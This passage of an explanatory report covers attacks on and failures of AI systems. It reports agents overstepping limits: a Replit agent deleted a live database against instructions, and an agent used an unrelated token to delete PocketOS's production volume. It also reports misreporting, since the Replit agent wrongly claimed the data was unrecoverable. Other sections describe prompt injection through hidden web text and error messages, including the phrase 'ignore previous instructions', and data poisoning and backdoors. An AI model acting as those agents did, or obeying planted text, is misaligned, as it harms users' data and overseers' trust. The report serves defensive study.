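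Others exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, with some entries written by AI. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the attacks caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not show any. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would therefore count this one as an attack with victims.

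Larger losses may have occurred elsewhere. Rescana, another security company, cites a LinkedIn post about agents that were tricked with Morse code into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency. A social media post is weak evidence, but this one is a reason not to claim that prompt injection has never cost anyone money.

### Instructions from Alibaba Cloud

Planted instructions can also come from a company the user has chosen to deal with. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when some of his requests began to fail. The error messages contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own instructions.

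Alibaba Cloud admitted in December 2026 that it had sent the text. It described the text as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer's agent did not supply the information, and the company has not said whether any other agent did.

This case is a problem for defences that sort sources into trusted and untrusted, because a developer could reasonably have trusted the official tool of a major cloud provider. A rule limiting where the agent may send data would have been more useful, because it applies regardless of who wrote the request.

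### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the most complete public count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches to exclude articles that only discuss prompt injection. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, across 285 hosts.

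After adding pages from two other search services, the researchers had 15,387 of these instructions. More than half tried to disrupt AI systems, for example by telling them to output random numbers. Thousands tried to protect content from copying or to expose automated visitors, about 1,500 promoted a product, website or person, and only 13 sought secret data. In the Common Crawl data, the websites' own operators wrote about 81 percent of the instructions.

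The researchers then tested a sample of 100 instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page. Small open models followed the planted text in 4.2 percent of trials, and commercial models whose weights are not public did so in 0.6 percent. The test did not involve agents with tools, and the instructions, which people had put on the web, were much cruder than the attacks in Gray Swan's contests.

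Eight pages per million is a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site can show its instructions only to AI visitors. The EchoLeak email avoided obvious phrases to get past Microsoft's classifier, so this kind of search would probably have missed it. Web scans also don't cover private email.

Two companies have published similar searches but give no totals. Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and found that the number of malicious instructions rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It found few sophisticated attacks, and many of the malicious instructions looked like pranks or experiments.

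*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes 12 cases of web pages containing instructions meant to manipulate AI systems. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such pages. The report also describes a page, not among the 12, with 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve a scam. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack has worked on a checker in use. In its data, 28.6 percent of the instructions were meant only to produce irrelevant output, and 14.2 percent were meant to destroy data. One of the 12 cases, a fake offer of running shoes, is on a site that also appears in Zscaler's report, so adding up companies' findings would count some attacks twice.

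### Poisoned training data and poisoned search results

For years, attackers have poisoned systems that learn from their users. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as "not spam". In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it because users had got it to post racist messages, in some cases by asking it to repeat their words.

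In today's language models, the effects of poisoned training data are hard to tell apart from those of poisoned search results. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false article can affect an answer even if it was not in the training data. A search provider can block a bad page immediately, but a false claim learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains it. Asking the same question with web search turned off can help show which problem a chatbot has.

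The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network produces at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the Project suggested that their real audience might be AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites to AI companies among others, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

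However, several of the chatbots linked to the network's articles, which suggests the chatbots found them by searching. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found false claims in only 5 percent of answers. About 8 percent of answers cited the network, mostly on topics that few reliable sources covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information explained these results better than deliberate manipulation of the models. NewsGuard had built its questions around claims the network was spreading, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Neither study shows whether the articles changed any model through its training.

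Some people openly try to spoil training data. Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn false associations. Artists and others downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous campaign that asks website owners to feed subtly faulty material to the programs that collect training data. Its organisers cited the finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade or Poison Fountain has damaged a commercial model.

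Attackers have also uploaded tampered models to public libraries. In 2024, the software security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. These files hid ordinary harmful code that ran when someone loaded the model, so they were more like the Cline package than a backdoor learned in training.

Assistants that remember facts between conversations can be poisoned without any training. In February 2026, Microsoft, which sells security products, reported that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. It found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. This form of prompt injection has a lasting effect because the assistant rereads the planted entry in later conversations, though the user can delete it. Microsoft counted attempts and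 did not establish how many assistants had stored the text.

No major developer has publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a backdoor in one of its released models through web data. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that few people have tried, because a well-made backdoor would leave few signs until someone used the trigger.

### What incident records leave out

Victims often cannot tell that they have been attacked. EchoLeak was designed to hide its source, and an agent tricked into making a $3 payment may list it as an ordinary expense.

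A recent study of prompt theft, a different crime from prompt injection, shows how long attacks on AI systems can go unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and decoy login details. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that third parties opened the addresses and used the logins. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing prompts from three AI hosting companies. The theft came to light only because of the decoys.

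Companies may also keep quiet about attacks or misjudge them. On 11 February 2026, Cline told Khan that it had cancelled every stolen token and that users did not need to do anything. The attacker published the altered package six days later. The public learned about Alibaba Cloud's prompts because one developer examined an error message. Several experts convened by the US Government Accountability Office for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for cyber defenders.

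Incident records rarely include failed attempts, so they cannot provide a success rate. Gray Swan could calculate one for its contests because it recorded every attempt, but nobody knows how many agents visited the fake Python page and ignored its instructions. The absence of known payments would be good evidence that most agents resist such pages if a million agents had visited, but weak evidence if only ten had.

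### Why there are few confirmed victims

One explanation is that the danger is overstated. Most planted instructions on the web are crude, and commercial models rarely follow them. Many of the warnings come from companies that sell protection, and the best-documented attack with victims installed harmless software. Criminals also have easier methods, and those who can use them have little reason to learn how to hijack an agent. One of the GAO's examples is an unskilled attacker who used AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices in February 2026.

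Google offers a different explanation, that agents have only recently become worth attacking. Earlier AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably, even when an attacker controlled them. Today's agents are more capable, and attackers can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The Cline attack and the payment pages also date from 2026, although more people were looking for such attacks by then.

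The evidence supports the first explanation for the planted text now on the open web, most of which poses little danger to a leading model. But it does not show that agents are safe from a skilled attacker. An attacker hijacked Cline's agent with a single issue title, and the harm stayed small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program. Google's explanation fits this case better, but its forecast of more and better attacks rests largely on a 32 percent rise over three months from an unknown starting point.

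Companies could use decoys to help find out whether successful attacks are becoming more common. They could place fake passwords and payment details where only a hijacked agent would be likely to use them, then track how often the decoys are used as the number of agents grows. This method would not rely on victims to notice attacks.

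## Edge-case failures recorded in vehicles and software agents

Accidents without an attacker are easier to study than attacks, at least on the road. Driverless cars record what their sensors detected and how their software responded, and US authorities investigate the worst failures and publish their findings. Three of these cases show how a car can fail in a situation its designers had not prepared it for.

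### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
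|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second wait begins |
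| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound and plan to slow gradually |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road.

The car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

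Two other design choices made the outcome worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the software waited one second before reacting to an emergency. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. The car hit at 39 mph, and hard braking could still have reduced that speed.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. Uber's software also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than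 10 mph in the other three.

A pedestrian crossing mid-block was a foreseeable input. The city had put up signs against crossing there, beside a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but by the 3/n rule, even that many trips without a death would show only that the death rate was below about one in 17,000 trips.

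### The Cruise car that drove on

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi then dragged her 20 feet, according to *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause of a robotaxi crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. It classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but in this case the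 car dragged the woman underneath it.

A developer could reasonably have failed to predict this exact chain of events, but could still foresee that someone may be under a car after a collision. Designers can plan for that without knowing how the person got there, for example by keeping the car still after any contact with a pedestrian until someone has checked around it.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. In published notes on an investigation that a law firm did for Cruise, Luu writes that the company's leadership and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that morning. So even the relatively good record on driverless cars depends partly on what companies choose to tell regulators.

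### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo (2026) described what the cars did in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

The cars detected that the traffic lights were out and treated the junctions as four-way stops, as Waymo had designed them to. In some cases the software requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for an answer. This worked for the first few hours. At around 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

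A small excess of requests for remote assistance can cause long delays. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 150 requests arrived every minute, the queue would grow by ten a minute, and 300 cars would be waiting after half an hour. Each new request would then take more than two minutes to reach an assistant, even though demand was only 7 percent above capacity.

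Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area, some because of ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day.

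The stalled cars got in the way of emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car blocked its route, and a fire engine that another car delayed on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

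Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", but the city argued that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen. The city's argument is stronger, since Waymo had already programmed its cars for dark traffic lights and had handled smaller outages. It had not planned for hundreds of cars needing help at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and had not adapted them as its fleet grew. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

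### School buses and the limits of a repair

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for a school bus. Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

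The fault arose when a software release in August interacted badly with an existing rule that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, after which some of them wrongly classified themselves as obstructing the school bus and moved off. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car to prioritise waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

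Violations continued after the update. The Austin school district in Texas gave Waymo a video from 1 December in which a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another Austin case, on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

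The November repair could not have prevented the January violation, which had a different cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. Waymo had added the remote check to make its cars more cautious, but in this case the car would have been safer without it.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified occurred after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

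Waymo's repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. The first known incident with this cause was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Waymo finished the repair. If there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, for example, most would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. Nobody can calculate the real change until NHTSA publishes the number of incidents and of encounters with school buses.

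### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to crash much less often than human drivers. At a March 2026 hearing on the power cut, the company said its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in San Francisco. It did not give the mileage or a confidence interval at the hearing, and both matter because serious crashes are rare. For example, if Waymo's cars had three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 25, the reduction would be 88 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 65 to 98 percent.

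Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a more detailed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver through January 2025 and compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated (76 to 98 percent). The researchers found no type of crash for which Waymo's rate was significantly higher than the human rate.

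The researchers work for the company, but they took its crash data from reports that federal rules require. A more important limitation is that the software keeps changing. The school-bus fault first appeared in an August 2025 release, seven months after the study's data ended, so no analysis of that data could have revealed it.

A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver on average and still fail in conditions that a human would handle easily. The overall crash rate is Σ pᵢrᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition i and rᵢ is the crash rate in that condition. The table uses invented figures, with crash rates per million miles.

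| Condition | Share of miles | Human crash rate | Driverless crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| All | 100% | 10 | 2 |

The driverless car has 80 percent fewer crashes overall than human drivers but is 50 times as dangerous in rare conditions. This pattern is plausible because alcohol, fatigue and distraction cause many human crashes and do not affect software. But a human driver can use general knowledge in an unfamiliar situation, for example to realize that a person who has just disappeared in front of the car may be underneath it.

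Driverless cars also share their software, so one flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. Unlike human drivers, hundreds of them can end up waiting for the same call centre during a power cut. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, and that clearing them may be difficult if the company handles each car separately.

Crash statistics leave out some of these failures. The cars that delayed the ambulance and the cars that passed school buses did not hit anything. A patient who dies because an ambulance is late would not appear in a comparison of crash rates.

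### Software agents that deleted data

Software agents have no equivalent of the NTSB, so the evidence on their accidents comes mostly from the people affected. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. He had told the agent not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

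In April 2026, a similar accident affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its login details failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the company's live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

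PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, kept backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed both. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but its customers could not have done this themselves.

Both situations were foreseeable. Failed logins are routine in programming, and companies have long separated live data from test data because people also delete the wrong database. After the accident, Replit's chief executive said the company would separate live and test data automatically and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

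A working restore function limited the harm at Replit, and the hosting provider's intervention limited it at PocketOS. Lemkin's written instruction did not protect his data, because the agent still had permission to delete it. The token at PocketOS also allowed far more than the task required. Confinement is meant to remove these weaknesses, and the fixes work whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake.

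### Stating and monitoring an operating range

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is allowed to drive. Uber limited its test cars in the Tempe area to mapped routes and a maximum of 45 mph, and excluded motorways, heavy rain and snow. These limits covered roads and weather but not the behaviour of people, and the fatal crash happened within them when the car met a situation it could not handle.

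Limiting where and when a vehicle operates can reduce risk while the company works on a repair. In May 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps until it had a full remedy, according to an NHTSA notice (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, a fault that led to a recall of up to 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026).

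A car can detect that it has reached its limit and still respond wrongly. In the flooding case, the software could detect water that might be too deep, but its response was too weak. In the power cut, each car recognised its own dark traffic light, but no system measured how many cars across the city were requesting help. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a whole region as without power, which reduces the number of requests the cars make.

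Developers can monitor software agents in a similar way. A program could halt an agent that is assigned to a test environment but tries to use a login for the live one. This check would have stopped the PocketOS deletion without developers having to predict why the agent would attempt it.

### Choosing a safe fallback

When a system cannot continue safely, it needs a fallback, a simpler action that reduces the danger. For a car, the fallback is usually to stop in place or pull over. The better choice depends on the situation, which the car may have misjudged.

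Suppose a car has just had a collision and there is a probability p that someone is underneath. If moving the car would cause harm H to that person, and blocking the lane would cause harm B, the car should stay where it is when

p · H > B

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for ten minutes, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is under it exceeds 0.01 percent. The Cruise car's software instead chose its response from a single, incorrect classification of the collision.

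In the power cut, stopping was the hazard. B is small when a single stopped car is a nuisance at a junction, but hundreds of stopped cars can block ambulances across a city, so B also depends on what all the other cars are doing. A fallback that is safe for each car can therefore be dangerous when the whole fleet uses it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the same concern about robotaxis stopping after an earthquake, flood or fire.

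Suspending the whole service was not a quick solution either. Incident reports in San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars already on the road still had to finish their trips or find somewhere to stop. Waymo told city officials that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. A fleet operator therefore needs to know where its cars can go and start a shutdown before they become stuck.

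Stopping is usually safer for a software agent, but it can leave a task half finished. If an agent moves money between two accounts and stops after the first step, the money may be missing from both. Databases solve this with transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all. Transactions do not help once the agent has completed a wrong change.

### Human takeover

Human takeover works only if the person has enough time, attention and information. Uber's operator had little time or attention. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but gave no warning for the next second. The software usually worked well, which also made inattention more likely, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency. The operator spent 34 percent of her time looking down while the car was moving, and Uber rarely reviewed the video that would have shown this. The NTSB concluded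 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Remote assistance gives people more time, because the car waits for them, but requests can queue, as they did during the power cut, and an assistant can give a wrong answer, as in the January school-bus incident. For school buses, Waymo could let assistants tell a car to keep waiting but not let them overrule active signals that the software has detected. Some cars would then wait too long, but that is a smaller risk next to a single bus than at hundreds of dark junctions.

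The last resort in San Francisco was for people to move the cars themselves. Firefighters can do this once Waymo releases control of a car, but it takes them away from the emergency. Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the city's crews should not have to do this. It declined to say how many remote assistants it has for each car, one of the figures the city would need to judge whether the next outage will go better.

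When an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, a person watching it may not be able to stop it in time, so a person has to approve the deletion beforehand. The approval request has to state clearly what the agent will delete. Developers should require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, so that people don't approve requests blindly.

### Backups and undo

Software has an advantage over vehicles because many of its mistakes are reversible, but a backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it too. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the data and its backups. The usual precaution is to keep a copy under a separate account whose login the agent never receives, and to practise restoring it.

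Delayed deletion offers similar protection. The service marks the data as deleted but keeps it for several days, so the agent can still finish its task and the owner has time to notice a mistake and cancel the command.

The owner also needs a way to check the state of the data without relying on the agent. Replit's agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin might have lost it if he had believed the agent. An independent log of every command would show what the agent did, even if the agent's summary was false.

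Backups cannot recall a confidential email or reverse a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. Developers can instead briefly delay such messages and payments, set a spending limit, or require approval. Car designers have even fewer options because nothing can undo a collision, so they have to prevent the failure or reduce the speed at which it happens.

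## Guarantees that can be proved

When nobody can undo a failure, designers would like proof that it cannot happen, which tests and incident records can't provide. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's output cannot change under any attack within a stated limit. If g is the model, x the original input and S the set of altered inputs within the limit, the certificate proves that

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in S

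The attacker's skill and number of attempts make no difference as long as the altered input stays in S. But a certificate does not show that the original answer was right or that acting on it is safe. For example, a vision system could have a certificate for its picture of the stop sign on the road crew's truck, and the car would still brake on the motorway.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain certificates from any image classifier, however large.

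1. Software makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the counts, the software calculates a lower bound pA on how often the classifier gives the top label under such noise, and an upper bound pB for the runner-up.
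4. The answer cannot change if an attacker moves the picture by less than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed value has a 99 percent chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

The bounds come from sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. By the 3/n rule, if all 300 noisy copies get the expected label, pA is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. The rule is more reliable here than in road tests because the software generates the noise and can make the trials independent.

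The method works because an attacker who moves the picture by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much each label's share can change. With two possible labels, the top label's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, that is 63 percent for d = 1 and 47 percent for d = 1.2, so the majority label can change at some distance between those two. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this bound cannot be improved for this kind of noise without knowing more about the classifier.

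The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who stayed within a radius of 1.16 and changed all the values equally could change each by less than one level, which nobody would notice.

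Rotating a picture moves it far beyond the certified radius. If the rotation changes a tenth of the values by 50 levels each, the distance is about 24, or 20 times the radius. A picture of something new differs too much from an old picture to be covered by the old picture's certificate. The software can calculate a new certificate, but this would only show that small changes to the new picture do not affect its label, and the label may still be wrong.

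Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct for 67 percent of pictures, and both correct and certified for 49 percent. For a radius of 3.0, these figures were 44 and 12 percent. They date from 2019, but the trade-off comes from the method, since a larger radius requires more noise.

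### Partition voting against poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a similar idea to training data. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k separate parts, based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every input. If an attacker adds or removes one example, only one part changes, so at most one vote can change.

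Suppose 250 models vote on a road sign. 150 choose "stop", 60 choose "give way" and the rest choose other signs. Each changed vote can take one from "stop" and give it to "give way", so 45 changes would produce a tie at 105 each. The certified number of additions and removals is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the top two counts, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker therefore cannot change the answer with 44 additions or removals. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The same vote therefore protects against only 22 altered examples.

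The proof holds however well the poison is designed, even if the data already contains some. But the certificate can never exceed half the number of models, and each extra model leaves less data for the others. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test pictures still had a correct, certified answer.

| Task | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
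|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 50 pictures or fewer, so thousands of models can vote. Road signs are harder to learn, and doubling the number of models made each one so inaccurate that the certificate also shrank.

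*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partition voting also protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. This assumption is reasonable when the trigger is an odd phrase that a clean model has not learned to associate with any particular output.

Large language models need far too much data for this method. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a certificate against 250 additions requires a lead of about 500 votes, so at least 500 models would have to give the same answer. Their 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with only 26 million parameters. Larger models would learn little from so little data, and the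 service would have to run all 500 to produce each word. Developers instead train one model on all their data, so a single poisoned document can influence any of its outputs.

Partition voting may be close to the best possible defence. If a model needs n examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can train at most N/n models on separate partitions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of that limit.

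### Partition voting for fine-tuning

Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, which needs much less data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter open model to choose the right tool for a request, each on a separate set of 100 examples. Together the copies chose correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the copies choose another valid tool.

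Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require many more processors. All 500 copies also start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

Choosing a tool is a single decision, but each word of a written answer depends on the words before it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of three small models on human preferences between answers. Their best method provably protected, on average, the first eight tokens of an answer from one poisoned example, but only about the first token from nine. Proving that an attacker cannot induce one particular harmful answer is easier, because most changes to the wording do not produce that answer.

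Voting also helped against an attack larger than the proven limit. An existing attack that poisoned 10 percent of the preference data succeeded up to 49 percent of the time against a single model, but less than 6 percent of the time against the 20 copies. A certificate for 20 models can cover at most ten changes, so this result is experimental, not proved, and an attack designed to beat the vote might succeed more often. Ghitu and Wicker leave prompt injection and backdoors with triggers as open problems.

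### Verifying a neural network

Verification analyses a single network and needs no votes. The user specifies a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs U. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, the verifier then has to prove that

f(x) is not in U, for every x in X

where f is the network. One way to do this is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. If input a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and input b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes 2a − b must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for every layer. If the final range contains no unsafe output, the property holds for every input in X, including all those that nobody tried.

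The ranges a verifier calculates can be wider than the real ones. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the copies separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal pieces and checking each one narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. With five inputs, splitting each range into ten gives 100,000 combinations to check, so splitting every input is impractical for a picture, which has thousands of them.

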